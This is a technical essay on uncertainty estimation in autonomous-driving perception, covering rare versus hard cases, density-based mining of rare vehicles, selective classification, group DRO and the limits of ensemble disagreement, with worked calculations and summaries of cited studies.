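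The survey's scheme separates class imbalance, atypical examples within a class, and noise, but has no separate category for hard cases. Its atypical examples are those with "rare or ambiguous" features, such as a lobster against a cluttered background. In driving, this would group the trailer with the distant pedestrian, although only the trailer needs more labelling.

### How far inside the distribution?

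The line between rare and unfamiliar looks sharp, since the training data either contains an object or does not. But chance decides a good part of this. Suppose a type of vehicle appears on average in one of every N frames, and a team records N frames independently at random. The probability that the type is missing from all of them is

$$\left(1-\frac{1}{N}\right)^{N} \approx e^{-1} \approx 0.37$$

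for any large N. The probability that it appears exactly once is about the same, and it appears more than once about 26% of the time. If there were 1,000 types of vehicle this rare, the training data would lack about 370 of them, even though they were just as common on the road as the other 630.

All 1,000 types are in-distribution, but the network has seen no examples of about 370 of them, just as it has seen none of a moose. Abrecht and colleagues distinguish the population distribution, which is what occurs in the world, from the sample distribution, which is what the recordings contain and all that developers see.

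Real frames are not independent, which makes the problem worse. A trailer that stays in view for 20 seconds appears in 200 frames at ten frames a second. If trailers take up one frame in N on average but always appear in runs of 200, a recording of N frames contains on average 1/200 of an encounter and has about a 99.5% chance of containing no trailer at all. The relevant sample size is the number of separate encounters, so a dataset of millions of frames can be a small sample of rare vehicles.

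These runs can also distort test results. If frames of the same trailer are in both the training and test sets, the detector is tested on images very similar to its training images, and its score on rare vehicles will be too high. Abrecht and colleagues warn of this leakage and mention Cityscapes, a public dataset of street scenes that assigns each city to only one of its training and evaluation sets.

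Being inside the distribution is therefore a matter of degree. A type the team expects to encounter ten times will be missing from about one dataset in 22,000, and a type with an expected count of 0.1 will be missing from nine in ten. Even the moose may belong on this scale. If one crosses the recorded roads every 50 years on average, two years of recording will miss it 96% of the time, even though moose are part of the local traffic. Moose differ in kind from other rare cases only if the recordings come from somewhere without moose, or if the detector has no class for them.

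### Unusual examples and wrong labels

During training, a network gives low probability to the labels of both unusual and mislabelled examples, so a list of its hardest examples will contain both kinds. In *A Tale Of Two Long Tails*, D'souza, Nussbaum and colleagues (2021) tested whether extra information could separate them. They built training sets from CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, collections of small photographs in 10 and 100 classes, in which they knew which images were atypical (20%), which had randomly shuffled labels (20%) and which were typical (60%).

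They defined "atypical" in two ways. In the first, atypical images appeared once in the training set and typical ones twice. In the second, atypical images were those that fitted worst with the rest of the data according to an existing consistency score. They then trained a network for 60 passes through the data and ranked the images by the probability it gave to each image's recorded label.

When the researchers trained the network on only the original images, the atypical and mislabelled groups overlapped heavily, and the overlap grew during training until the ranking could not distinguish them. When they added randomly flipped and cropped copies, the atypical images rose in the ranking while the mislabelled ones stayed at the bottom. Extra views of an unusual horse help a network learn that it is a horse, whereas a horse labelled "donkey" still does not resemble the other images with that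 label, however many views are added. Late in training the mislabelled images also began to rise, which the researchers attributed to memorisation.

The groups separated best when, after the first three passes, the researchers altered only the 20% of images with the lowest probabilities. On CIFAR-10, this also gave the best test accuracy. In the version with duplicated images, accuracy was 83.1%, compared with 67.7% when they altered every image and 60.7% when they altered none. On CIFAR-100, it separated the groups well, but accuracy was 48.8%, compared with 54.3% when they altered every image.

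The method applies the definition of epistemic uncertainty quite directly, by adding information and seeing which errors shrink. It would be harder to apply to trailers. The difference between one copy and two is much smaller than the difference between ten trailers and 100,000 vehicles, and flipping an image of one trailer adds little information about the shape of the next. The ranking also depends on the recorded label, which is available during training but not on the road. In driving, its natural use would be cleaning up a training set before paying for more recordings.

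### Waymo's test of rare against hard

The main test of the distinction in autonomous driving comes from Jiang and colleagues at Waymo, who equated rare cases with epistemic uncertainty and hard cases with aleatoric uncertainty. They trained a detector on a tenth of the labelled data, then compared two scores for choosing which of the remaining vehicles to send to human labellers.

One score measures how few similar vehicles there are. The detector's last layers hold a map of the scene from above, with a list of features at each location. For each detected vehicle, a program takes the strongest feature values inside its box and compresses them to ten numbers, x. A normalizing flow then estimates how densely the other vehicles populate the region around x. A flow is an invertible function f, trained so that its outputs z = f(x) follow a simple bell-shaped distribution. The density at x follows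 from the rule for changing variables:

$$\log p(x) = \log p(z) + \log\left|\det \frac{dz}{dx}\right|$$

The determinant corrects for how much f stretches or squeezes the space near x. The rareness score is −log p(x), which is high where similar vehicles are scarce. In earlier work, flows fitted to raw images sometimes gave unfamiliar images higher probabilities than familiar ones. Jiang and colleagues avoided this by fitting the flow to the detector's features, which reflect what an object is more than its pixel patterns do.

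The other score measures disagreement in a deep ensemble of five detectors. It is the variance of their confidence scores for each vehicle, counting a miss as zero. If three detectors give a vehicle 0.9 and two miss it, the variance is 0.19.

Detectors can disagree about a vehicle because it is rare or because it is hard to see. To remove the hard ones, the researchers kept only vehicles that had more than 200 lidar points and were less than 50 metres away. These vehicles are easy to see, so if the detectors still disagree about them, the likely reason is a lack of training examples.

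With each method, the researchers chose 1,268 tracks, about 3% of those available. (A track is one object followed through successive frames.) They then retrained the detector on the original tenth plus the chosen tracks, and used the detector's own outputs as labels for everything else. In the last two mining rows below, a stronger automatic labeller, which looks at five frames at a time, supplied those labels instead. Jiang and colleagues report these results, with average precision for all vehicles, for regular ones between three and seven metres, and for large ones above seven metres:

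| Choice of tracks | Large vehicles among them | All | Regular | Large |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (a tenth of the labels only) | – | 0.845 | 0.853 | 0.378 |
| Random | 2.60% | 0.873 | 0.881 | 0.355 |
| Variance of five detectors | 13.72% | 0.869 | 0.879 | 0.353 |
| Variance with filter | 24.61% | 0.886 | 0.893 | 0.478 |
| Density | 30.60% | 0.882 | 0.888 | 0.483 |
| Density, automatic labeller | 30.60% | 0.906 | 0.913 | 0.533 |
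| Density with filter, automatic labeller | 31.86% | 0.904 | 0.909 | 0.571 |
| All human labels | – | 0.895 | 0.900 | 0.602 |

Selecting by variance alone yielded 174 large vehicles, compared with 33 in the random selection, but the retrained detector was no better on large vehicles. With the filter added, the score on large vehicles rose to 0.478. Variance alone probably didn't help because many of the large vehicles it selected were far away or mostly hidden, so the detector could learn little from them.

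Another experiment supports this. The researchers used the true labels, which no real system would have, to pick the tracks on which the detector had been most wrong or least confident. A detector trained with those tracks scored 0.341 on large vehicles, slightly worse than one trained with random tracks. Many of the original detector's errors were on hard objects, so even a perfect list of its errors was a poor guide to choosing more training data. This result counts against using an error score to find rare cases, but not against using one as an alarm, which should flag hard cases too.

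The filter's 200-point minimum favours large vehicles whether or not they are rare, because a 20-metre trailer returns more lidar points than a car at the same distance. This may account for some of the rise from 13.72% to 24.61%. But the filter also improved the score on regular vehicles from 0.879 to 0.893, which a preference for size alone would not explain. Selecting the vehicles with the largest predicted boxes gave a score of 0.498 on large vehicles, but the score on regular vehicles fell to 0.871, below that of random selection.

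The automatic labeller accounts for part of the best results. Without any mined tracks, it brought the score for large vehicles to 0.419 and for regular ones to 0.910. The fairest evidence for mining therefore comes from comparing rows that share a labeller, such as 0.353 against 0.478. The tables give no spread over repeated training runs, so small differences such as 0.478 against 0.483 do not show that density beats filtered variance.

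Because size only stands in for rareness, finding a motorcycle underneath a trailer would not count as a success by this measure.

### Low density and missed objects

For a check that does not depend on size, the researchers sorted all labelled vehicles by estimated density and divided them into groups of 2%. In each group they computed the detector's recall, the share of real objects it finds. Recall correlated strongly with density for every detector they tried, including the one trained on all the human labels.

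The fully trained detector performed much worse on rare objects. Under the stricter rule for matching predicted boxes to true ones in the paper's supplement, its average precision was 0.730 on all vehicles and 0.178 on the rarest 5%. For pedestrians, under the looser matching rule, the figures were 0.757 and 0.111. Mining rare pedestrians raised average precision on the rarest 5% from 0.038 with random selection to 0.060, a large relative gain, but the detector still performed very poorly on them.

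Some of that gap may not come from rareness. The rarest vehicles included boxes around protruding ducts and a loading ramp, and a detector also loses points for not reproducing the mislabelled boxes among them. Hard objects may also have unusual features, because little of a mostly hidden car is visible to the detector. So a link between low density and low recall does not by itself show that too few examples cause the misses. The retraining results are better evidence, because adding the chosen examples reduced the errors.

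The researchers also had to adjust the boundary between rare and hard cases by hand, because no single number of lidar points works for every type of object. They lowered the filter's threshold from 200 points to 10 for pedestrians, who are much smaller than cars.

All of this took place offline, on stored recordings, so the program could rank every vehicle in the collection and take the top 3%. A car has to assess each object as it appears, and using density as a run-time alarm raises other problems. The mining also started from objects that a detector had found, so it could not rank a vehicle that the detector had missed altogether.

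### "In-category, out-of-distribution"

Jiang and colleagues call rare vehicles "in-category, out-of-distribution" because they regard finding them as a form of out-of-distribution detection. To support this, they compared the densities the flow assigned to several groups. Vehicles in the training and validation sets had almost identical density distributions. Densities were lower for vehicles from Kirkland, a separate part of the dataset recorded in another area, mostly in rain, and much lower for pedestrians put through the vehicle detector.

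Density therefore fell for rare vehicles, for a new region and for an unknown category, so it makes sense to put all three on one scale. This fits the calculation above, in which chance decides whether a rare type has one training example or none. But if "in-distribution" means "having high density", a trailer can be outside the distribution of a dataset that contains it. The boundary of the distribution then depends on a threshold that someone has to choose.

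The wording also affects how people read test results. An evaluator might show that a score separates pedestrians from vehicles, or Kirkland from the other cities, and report that it detects out-of-distribution objects. A reader who understands that term more broadly could take this as evidence that the score also finds oversized trailers. That claim would need a separate test, because a score can drop sharply for a new category but hardly at all for an unusual member of a familiar one.

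Low density is also different from having few examples. The flow works with the detector's learned features, so a trailer whose features resemble those of an ordinary truck will lie in a dense region even if there are only ten like it. It is clearer to call the trailer in-distribution because of where it comes from, and to state separately how many examples there are and how dense its region is.

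### How datasets choose rare scenes

Newer datasets try to collect rare situations deliberately. *Reasoning models do not yet follow their reasoning in autonomous driving* (Wagner, Taş and colleagues, 2026) introduces KITScenes LongTail, a set of 1,000 nine-second scenes from Karlsruhe, Heidelberg, Mannheim and the Black Forest. The team recorded for two years from late 2023, chose routes with many construction zones and intersections, and selected recordings of bad weather, road closures and accidents.

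To decide what else counts as rare, they compared their scenes with nuScenes, an established dataset from Boston and Singapore. They ranked its categories from most to least frequent and treated everything beyond the first 80% as the long tail. About 88% of nuScenes scenes are in daylight, so night scenes count as rare. Driving straight and ordinary turns make up about 90% of its manoeuvres, so all others count too. They also included overtaking and lane changes at more than 100 km/h, because the top speed in nuScenes is about 60 km/h.

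By this rule, a situation can make up 12% of a dataset, making it 1,200 times as common as ten trailers among 100,000 vehicles, and still be long-tail. Night scenes are also hard, because cameras capture less in the dark. Overtaking at motorway speed is routine in Germany but absent from nuScenes, so it is unfamiliar to a network trained only on nuScenes and ordinary for one trained on German motorways. The set also contains some ordinary driving at intersections, which the team included to test whether models follow instructions.

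Wagner and colleagues ran publicly available driving models on the scenes without further training and scored their planned paths from 0 (a crash) to 10 (like the expert driver). The best model averaged 5.06. Each model had its own training history, so a model could score low on a night-time construction zone because it had seen few such scenes or none, or because the images were too dark. The benchmark measures how well models handle unusual driving. To test epistemic scores on it, a researcher would first have to count similar scenes in each model's training data.

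Waymo's end-to-end driving dataset, released in 2025, takes a similar approach. According to Wagner and colleagues, it covers 12 US cities and tests planners on rare situations such as construction zones, debris on the road and special vehicles. Some other datasets choose interesting scenes by how the vehicles move, which could miss an odd object that the car drove past. Choosing scenes by named situation avoids that problem, but it finds only the kinds of rarity that somebody thought to name. An oversized trailer might be included as a special vehicle, but nobody can search by name for a subpopulation that exists only in a network's features.

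## Why one network can be confidently wrong on a rare case

Suppose a training set contains 1,000 scenes in which a car approaches a delivery van parked at the kerb. In 998 of them, the car should carry on. In the other two, it should brake because a child's feet are visible beneath the van. These two scenes are rare but not hard, since the camera image shows the feet. A network trained on all 1,000 scenes could still output "carry on" with near certainty the next time a child's feet are visible under a van.

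The usual explanation is that training on an average loss gives rare cases little weight, the network's features lose the cue that distinguishes them, and a large network memorises its few rare examples without learning what they have in common. These three premises are often treated as one, although they don't all describe the same network.

### One answer for a thousand scenes

Assume that the 1,000 scenes look alike to the network's features, so it has to give them all the same probability q of "carry on". The average loss over the group is

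$$L(q) = -0.998\,\ln q - 0.002\,\ln(1-q)$$

which is smallest at q = 0.998. The network is then calibrated over the group, because it outputs 99.8% and "carry on" is right 99.8% of the time. The entropy is only 0.02 bits. The network is also wrong on both scenes with the child.

Those two brake scenes each have a loss of 6.2, and together they make up 86% of the group's remaining loss. Training adjusts each weight using the gradient, the slope of the loss with respect to that weight. Each brake scene pulls on the output 499 times as hard as a "carry on" scene, but there are 499 times as many "carry on" scenes pulling the other way, so the pulls cancel and the output settles at 99.8% for "carry on".

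The planner cannot correct this error by weighing losses instead of following the most probable answer. If a needless stop has a loss of 1 and a collision has a loss of 1,000, as in the earlier pedestrian example, the car should brake, but it would brake for all 1,000 vans. If hitting the child has a loss of 400, it would brake for none. No choice of losses makes it brake only for the two vans with feet under them, because the network's output describes how often there are feet under a van, not which vans have them.

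Developers could instead give the rare scenes more weight. If each brake scene counts 499 times, the best single output is 50% for every van, which still doesn't tell the scenes apart. But the weighting raises the lowest possible average loss without the missing cue from 0.014 to 0.69, so a feature that separated the scenes would lower the loss about 48 times as much as before.

The 0.2% is also an unreliable estimate because it comes from only two events. If the true rate is two in a thousand, another 1,000 recordings would contain no brake scenes about 14% of the time and five or more about 5% of the time. A single output of 99.8% does not indicate how uncertain the estimate is.

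The premise's weakest assumption is that the features are the same. The images differ, so the features can match only if some part of the network discards the difference.

### A cue that seldom helped

Training strengthens a feature to the extent that it lowers the loss. A feature for "feet beneath a van" could lower the group's average loss by at most 0.014. If such vans appear in 1% of the training data, the feature could lower the overall average loss by at most 0.00014. Many training recipes also penalise large weights, so a feature will shrink if it adds more to the penalty than it takes off the loss.

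Other cues for braking, such as an upright figure or brake lights ahead, are useful in thousands of scenes. A network that relies on them does well almost everywhere. When these cues are absent, driving on is usually correct, so the network can be confident in driving on even in the rare case where it should brake.

*Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* (Jones, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020) describes the same problem in chest x-rays. Doctors commonly treat fluid around the lung with a chest tube, so a network trained to find the fluid can learn to look for the tube. It then fails on patients who have fluid but no tube, the ones who may still need a diagnosis.

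This premise may be wrong, because feet are common even if feet under vans are not. Any network that detects pedestrians probably has features for legs and shoes, so the cue may survive through most layers and lose its influence only near the output. The Waymo mining experiment supports this. Jiang and colleagues' density score used only the detector's own features, yet it picked out large vehicles far more often than random selection did. The features therefore contained much of what made these vehicles unusual, even though the detector performed poorly on them. The experiment can't show how many rare vehicles had features that looked ordinary, because the density score would have missed them.

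### Memorised examples

A network with millions of weights, trained for many passes through the data, can often fit every training scene. It can recognise the two brake scenes by a puddle or the lettering on the van instead of the feet, and its loss on both will fall almost to zero. When a child stands behind a different van on a dry road, those details are missing and the network treats the scene like the other 998.

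The network's confidence may then exceed 99.8%. Once it has fitted the two brake scenes separately, they no longer limit its output on the other scenes, and training can keep lowering the loss by moving that output towards 100%. If the output reaches 99.99%, it implies about one brake scene among 10,000 new vans of this kind, when there would actually be about 20. A large enough calibration test would reveal this overconfidence but would not identify the vans responsible.

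Vitaly Feldman's long-tail account treats each class as a mixture of common and rare subpopulations, and holds that memorising is useful for the rare ones. If a subpopulation has only one training example, the network may have to memorise it to get similar cases right. Feldman and Chiyuan Zhang tested this in 2020 by training thousands of image classifiers on random subsets of standard datasets. They found test images that the networks tended to classify correctly only if the training subset included one particular memorised image, which usually looked very similar to the test image.

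Memorising helps mainly with close matches. A network that has memorised one oversized trailer may recognise the same model from a similar angle but miss another trailer with a different load. Memorising is also a matter of degree. In D'souza and colleagues' experiment, flipped and cropped copies helped networks learn atypical images, which suggests that varied views can help a network learn a pattern from an isolated example.

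Pooling, where rare and common scenes get the same output, is most likely in a network that is small, heavily penalised for large weights, or trained in a single pass over a huge collection of recordings. Memorising is most likely in a large network that makes many passes over a smaller dataset. A lost cue can lead to either. In the van example, the two failures look like this:

| | Pooling | Memorising |
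|---|---|---|
| Output on the two brake scenes in training | 99.8% "carry on" | Nearly 100% "brake" |
| Output on a new brake scene | 99.8% "carry on" | Perhaps 99.99% "carry on" |
| Calibration on new scenes | Good | Overconfident |
| Effect of weighting the brake scenes 499 times | All outputs move to 50% unless the network learns the cue | Little, because their loss is already near zero |

A developer can distinguish the two failures by running the network on the rare examples it was trained on. A low score on new rare objects doesn't distinguish them, because both failures produce it. A real network can also show both failures, with some rare examples memorised and others pooled.

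### The curse of rarity

Rare events also make training less reliable. Liu and Feng (2024), in *Curse of rarity for autonomous vehicles*, trace this to the way training estimates the gradient. Computing the gradient over the whole dataset at every step would take too long, so the algorithm estimates it from a small random batch. A batch with 100 of the van scenes has about an 82% chance of including no scene with feet. Most steps therefore push the output towards "carry on", and an occasional step pushes it hard the other way.

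Liu and Feng compare two estimates of the gradient. One uses every example in the batch, and the other sets the contribution of ordinary examples to zero. If p is the probability that an example is safety-critical, they define its rarity as r = −log₁₀ p and prove that, under two assumptions,

$$\mathrm{Var}(\text{all examples}) \;\ge\; 10^{\,r}\cdot \mathrm{Var}(\text{critical examples only})$$

They describe this as variance that could grow exponentially with rarity. Since rarity is a logarithm, the factor 10ʳ is 1/p, which is 500 for two scenes in a thousand and a million for one in a million.

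The first assumption is that ordinary examples contribute nothing to the gradient on average. This suits Liu and Feng's example task of training simulated background vehicles to drive aggressively so that they expose faults in a car under test. Uneventful traffic contains no information about how to do that, so Feng, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles*, removed states that were not safety-critical from the training data. The assumption does not hold for the van, because at 99.8% the "carry on" scenes contribute exactly as much to the gradient as the brake scenes. A network trained on the brake scenes alone would stop for every van.

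The second assumption is that the size of an example's gradient does not depend on whether the example is critical. Liu and Feng argue that this is roughly true at the start of training, when the weights are random, but it is far from true once the output reaches 99.8% and each brake scene's gradient is 499 times as large as any other scene's. They say that neither assumption is strictly required in practice, and the batch arithmetic shows the noise without them. But this noise averages out over enough steps. It can explain why a network takes so long to learn a rare case, but not the pooled output of 99.8%, which would be the same with a perfectly measured gradient.

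Liu and Feng report that the imbalance in safety-critical driving perception tasks often exceeds a million to one, while the usual methods for rebalancing classes can handle up to about a thousand to one. They add that a dangerous outcome may require a run of errors over several frames, which is rarer than any single error. As a car's driving improves, critical events also become rarer, which leaves less data to learn from.

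### Training on near misses

If crashes are too scarce, developers could also train on near misses. *Simulating the Unseen* (2025) argues that learning from crashes alone is statistically inefficient, and that high-risk near misses would make a model's estimates more precise without more crash data. It cites SHRP2, a large study of everyday driving that recorded hundreds of crashes and thousands of near-crashes.

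University of Michigan Engineering's *Self-driving cars* (2026) reports that a group led by the university, including Liu, improved a vehicle's safety performance by 90% in tests at Mcity, the university's test facility, by training it on simulated crashes and near misses. The method gives these situations priority over routine driving, according to the Center for Connected and Automated Transportation's *Self-driving cars*, which summarises the same work. Liu says training is more effective with both kinds of event. He also describes a general difficulty in training AI, the "seesaw problem", in which engineers train a system on variations of one fault and a new fault later appears.

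The 90% figure is hard to interpret because neither announcement defines the safety measure or the baseline. Liu says near misses occur a thousand times more often than crashes in simulated testing, whereas the SHRP2 counts suggest a ratio nearer to ten. The settings differ, and the definitions may too. A looser definition of a near miss gives more examples, but they are less relevant to crashes.

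Adding near misses to the training data could help in the van example. If developers added 200 scenes in which a driver had to swerve around someone stepping out, and labelled them "brake", the pooled output would fall from 99.8% to about 83%. The network would also benefit more from learning the cue. But the Michigan work trains the algorithms that control a car's movement, and a perception error doesn't always produce a near miss. On a hundred quiet roads, a detector can draw a box that stops at a truck's cab and leaves out the trailer without another vehicle coming close.

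*Simulating the Unseen* proposes adding near misses for which the model's estimated crash probability exceeds a threshold. A model that confidently mistakes a dangerous scene for a safe one gives it a low crash probability, so this rule would leave out the scenes most useful for training the model.

OpenDriveLab's *World Engine* (2026) creates new examples from rare events in driving logs. It reconstructs each event as a photorealistic simulation, varies the surrounding traffic, and refines the driving network by reinforcement learning, which rewards the network for good outcomes instead of training it to copy recorded answers. This addresses memorising more directly, because a network that sees the same danger in many settings can no longer rely on a detail like a puddle. A person or program must still find the original event, and the variations cover only what the simulator can change.

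### What happens when a network declines to answer

Whatever causes the errors, a car could try to avoid them by acting only on confident outputs. In this approach, called selective classification, the model answers if its confidence is above a threshold and otherwise abstains. The share of cases it answers is its coverage. Jones and colleagues tested whether abstaining helps the groups on which a model does worst, using photographs, text and x-rays but no driving data.

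They chose five datasets in which a misleading cue usually goes with the right answer:

| Dataset | Examples | Task | Misleading cue |
|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | 202,599 photographs | Hair colour | Gender |
| Waterbirds | 11,788 photographs | Waterbird or landbird | Water or land in the background |
| CheXpert-device | 156,848 x-rays | Fluid around the lung | Chest tube or other device |
| CivilComments | 448,000 comments | Toxicity | Mention of Christianity |
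| MultiNLI | 412,349 sentence pairs | Whether one sentence follows from the other | Negation words |

Each combination of answer and cue, such as waterbirds on land, formed a group. The researchers trained standard networks without group labels to minimise the average loss, and then raised the confidence threshold.

Average accuracy rose on all five datasets. On CelebA, accuracy on the worst group fell, so the more confident the network was about a member of that group, the more likely it was to be wrong. On Waterbirds, CheXpert-device and CivilComments, worst-group accuracy rose at some thresholds and fell at others. On MultiNLI, worst-group accuracy rose from 65% to 75% as coverage dropped from 100% to 50%, but accuracy on the second-worst group rose from 77% to 95%. Confidence scores from Monte Carlo dropout gave similar results.

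To explain the fall, Jones and colleagues use the margin, which is the confidence c for a right answer and −c for a wrong one. For a choice between two answers, they compute c from the probability p of the chosen answer:

$$c = \tfrac{1}{2}\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$$

It is 0 at a probability of 50% and 1 at about 88%. A threshold τ removes every case with a margin between −τ and τ. If F(t) is the share of cases with a margin below t, the accuracy on the remaining cases is

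$$A(\tau) = \frac{1-F(\tau)}{F(-\tau) + 1 - F(\tau)}$$

Suppose the margins in a group follow a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation s. The ratio of right to wrong answers at confidence c is then exp(2μc/s²). If μ is positive, the ratio grows with confidence, so abstaining on low-confidence cases helps. If μ is negative, the network gets most of the group wrong and the ratio shrinks as confidence grows, so abstaining removes a larger proportion of the right answers than of the wrong ones. Jones and colleagues prove the same result for a wider family of symmetric distributions, where the effect of abstaining reverses at 50% accuracy. On CelebA, the worst group was below 50% accuracy before any abstention.

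In an invented example, margins are centred on 2 in 98% of cases and on −0.5 in the rare 2%, with a standard deviation of 1 in each group.

| | Answer everything | Answer only above c = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on all answered cases | 96.4% | 99.1% |
| Accuracy on the rare group | 31% | 18% |
| Rare group's share of all errors | 38% | 82% |

An evaluator who looked only at the first row would conclude that the threshold works very well.

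Accuracy can fall among the cases the network answers without the car facing more errors, because abstaining can't create a wrong answer. In this example, the threshold flags 62% of the rare group, compared with 16% of the common cases, and reduces unflagged errors in the rare group from 69 to 31 per hundred cases. The flag is useful, but it makes the rare cases that pass seem more reliable than they are. A planner that trusts every output above the threshold would trust rare-group outputs that are wrong 82% of the time.

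Even where abstaining raised the worst group's accuracy, it usually helped that group less than abstaining without regard to group would have. Jones and colleagues compared each model with a hypothetical one that kept the same numbers of right and wrong answers but chose them without regard to group, and the real models did substantially worse on the worst group. They also derived a condition that a model must meet to match this reference. If the error rate is 2% in the other groups and 20% in the worst group, a case from the worst group must be at least ten times as likely as a case from the others to fall right at 50% confidence. The larger the gap in accuracy before any abstention, the harder the condition is to meet.

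They therefore tried to close the gap during training. A method called group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO) replaces the average loss with the average loss of whichever group is currently doing worst:

$$\min_\theta \; \max_{g} \; \mathbb{E}\big[\ell(\theta; x, y) \mid g\big]$$

Accuracy and the distributions of margins both became much more even across the groups. Raising the threshold then consistently improved worst-group accuracy on all five datasets, at close to the reference rate, with small gaps remaining on Waterbirds and CheXpert-device.

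The experiments are most relevant to lost cues, because the researchers chose groups on which a shortcut fails, and such groups need not be as rare as ten trailers in 100,000 vehicles. Group DRO also requires a group label for every training example. A developer who already knows about feet under vans could label those examples, but a subpopulation that nobody has noticed would stay inside a larger group, and its errors would again be averaged with the rest of that group's.

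## Why several models can agree on the same wrong answer

A developer cannot label a rare group they haven't noticed, but disagreement among several networks might still expose it. In theory, networks trained from different random starts should give different outputs on a case with few training examples. Whether they do depends on which other cases the networks treat as similar to it.

### Two scenes, separated or pooled

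Take the two vans with a child's feet beneath them, among 998 harmless ones. Suppose a model treats the two as a group of their own and starts from a uniform prior, under which every braking probability between 0 and 1 is equally likely. After k "brake" scenes out of n, Bayes' rule gives a posterior with

$$\text{mean} = \frac{k+1}{n+2}, \qquad \text{variance} = \frac{\text{mean}\,(1-\text{mean})}{n+3}$$

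With braking in two cases out of two, the model gives braking a probability of 0.75 with a standard deviation of 0.19, so it favours braking but is uncertain. If it pools all 1,000 vans, the same formula gives 0.003 with a standard deviation of 0.002, so it is confident but wrong. Both calculations apply Bayes' rule correctly to the same recordings.

The epistemic part of the entropy split is more than 200 times larger for the first posterior (0.15 bits) than for the second (0.0007 bits). So having few examples of a group leads to high epistemic uncertainty only if the model separates that group. A network that pools the vans has 1,000 examples of what it treats as one kind of scene.

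An ensemble can flag the group even if only one of its members separates it. If nine networks output a braking probability of 0.003 and the tenth outputs 0.75, the epistemic score is 0.29 bits, which a monitor could easily detect. If all ten output 0.003, the score is zero. Networks that memorised the two scenes can also disagree, because one might rely on a puddle and another on the lettering on the van. But when the next child stands behind a plain van on a dry road, all of them output a low braking probability.

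### Errors that every member shares

Jiménez and colleagues analyse this kind of agreement with the bias-variance decomposition, a standard result in statistics. Let f(x) be the true average answer for input x, f̂(x) the prediction of one trained network, and f̄(x) the average prediction over all the networks that the same procedure could have produced. For squared error,

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(y-\hat f)^2\big] = \underbrace{\sigma^2}_{\text{noise}} + \underbrace{(f-\bar f)^2}_{\text{bias}^2} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\big[(\hat f-\bar f)^2\big]}_{\text{variance}}$$

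Better models or more data could reduce both the bias and the variance, so Jiménez and colleagues count both as epistemic. Disagreement between networks estimates only the variance.

Bias has two sources. Approximation error arises when a network cannot represent the right answer, as with the earlier detector whose boxes stop at 12 metres. Estimation bias arises when a network could represent it, but limited data and regularisation (such as a penalty on large weights) keep training from reaching it. Jiménez and colleagues think estimation bias deserves more attention, since large networks can represent almost any function. A network that never learns to use the feet under the van has this bias, and every member trained on the same scenes with the same penalty is likely to share it.

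Shared bias can still affect the aleatoric score. A network that outputs an estimate and a variance learns a variance of about

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\hat\sigma^2(x)\big] = \sigma^2(x) + \big(f(x)-\hat f(x)\big)^2$$

so a systematic error looks like noise. Suppose the detector with the 12-metre limit can tell oversized trailers from other trucks. It misses each trailer's length by 13 metres, so it learns a σ of about 13 metres for them. That would work as a warning, but an engineer who took it for sensor noise would buy a better lidar instead of removing the limit.

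If a detector can't tell long trailers from ordinary trucks, it spreads the trailers' errors over the whole pool. Suppose the pool contains ten 25-metre trailers and 990 trucks about eight metres long, measured with a σ of 0.5 metres. The best single output is then a length of 8.2 metres with a σ of 1.8 metres. This σ is more than three times the actual noise for ordinary trucks, but the trailers are still more than nine standard deviations from the predicted length.

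Jiménez and colleagues demonstrated both errors on a synthetic function whose true answer they knew. Each input x lies between 0 and 1, and the output is

$$y = \sin\!\left(\frac{1}{5(x+0.16)^3}\right) + \varepsilon, \qquad \sigma^2(x) = x^4$$

The curve oscillates quickly with almost no noise below x = 0.4, and is smooth and noisy above it. Only about 18% of the training points fall below 0.4, so the difficult region is also the sparse one.

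A deep ensemble of ten networks trained on this data failed to follow the oscillations on the left. Its aleatoric score was high there even though there was almost no noise, and its epistemic score was low even though the error was large. As the training set grew from 50 to 500 points, the epistemic score fell, but the predictions on the left were still badly off.

### Random starts and resampled data

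Disagreement can also miss part of the variance. A trained network depends on its random start and on which examples happened to be in the dataset. If γ stands for the random choices in training and D for the dataset, the variance of the prediction splits into

$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat f) = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_D\big[\mathrm{Var}_\gamma(\hat f)\big]}_{\text{procedural}} + \underbrace{\mathrm{Var}_D\big(\mathbb{E}_\gamma[\hat f]\big)}_{\text{data}}$$

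The procedural part of epistemic uncertainty is how much the prediction changes when engineers retrain the model on the same data from a different random start. The data part is how much it would change if they had recorded a different set of drives. Members of a deep ensemble usually share one dataset, so their disagreement measures only the procedural part. For example, another 1,000 van recordings might contain no brake scenes or five, but all ten ensemble members train on the same two brake scenes.

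To measure what the ensemble missed, Jiménez and colleagues built a reference by drawing 20 datasets from the synthetic function and training networks from ten random starts on each. The ensemble's variance was close to the procedural part of the reference but smaller than the total.

They repeated the check on real data about the duration of New York taxi trips. They could not draw new datasets from the past, so they divided 1.2 million training trips into 100 separate subsets and trained five networks on each. They used these networks as the reference for judging methods that used only 1% of the trips. The table gives the average epistemic variance in each test, and the taxi reference value is calculated from the gaps they report.

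| Method | Synthetic, 100 points | Synthetic, 500 points | Taxi trips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 0.041 | 0.013 | 0.0129 |
| Deep ensemble | 0.007 | 0.004 | 0.0083 |
| Ensemble on resampled data | 0.006 | 0.003 | 0.0082 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.009 | 0.008 | 0.0106 |
| Laplace approximation | 4.211 | 0.487 | 0.0137 |
| Hamiltonian Monte Carlo | 2.131 | 0.378 | 0.1148 |

On the taxi data, the deep ensemble captured about 64% of the reference variance on average. Its estimate was too low on about 80% of trips according to the paper's text, though a figure caption implies 70%. About three quarters of the reference variance was procedural, so with this much data the choice of random start contributed more of the variance than the choice of trips. The figures for the synthetic data are less precise. For 100 points, the ensemble's value of 0.007 has a standard deviation of 0.011 over five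 runs.

Jiménez and colleagues advise developers of safety-critical systems to treat epistemic estimates as lower bounds on the reducible uncertainty, to check for bias with held-out data or expert knowledge, and to use several methods. Treating the estimates as lower bounds suits ensembles and dropout, but on the synthetic data the Laplace approximation and Hamiltonian Monte Carlo gave values far above the reference. On the taxi trips, the Laplace approximation was only about 6% too high, while Hamiltonian Monte Carlo was almost nine times too high. Both methods approximate the posterior over weights, and the researchers attribute their high values on small datasets to a failure to learn the function. A poorly fitted method can therefore greatly overestimate epistemic uncertainty, so an epistemic score is not guaranteed to be a lower bound.

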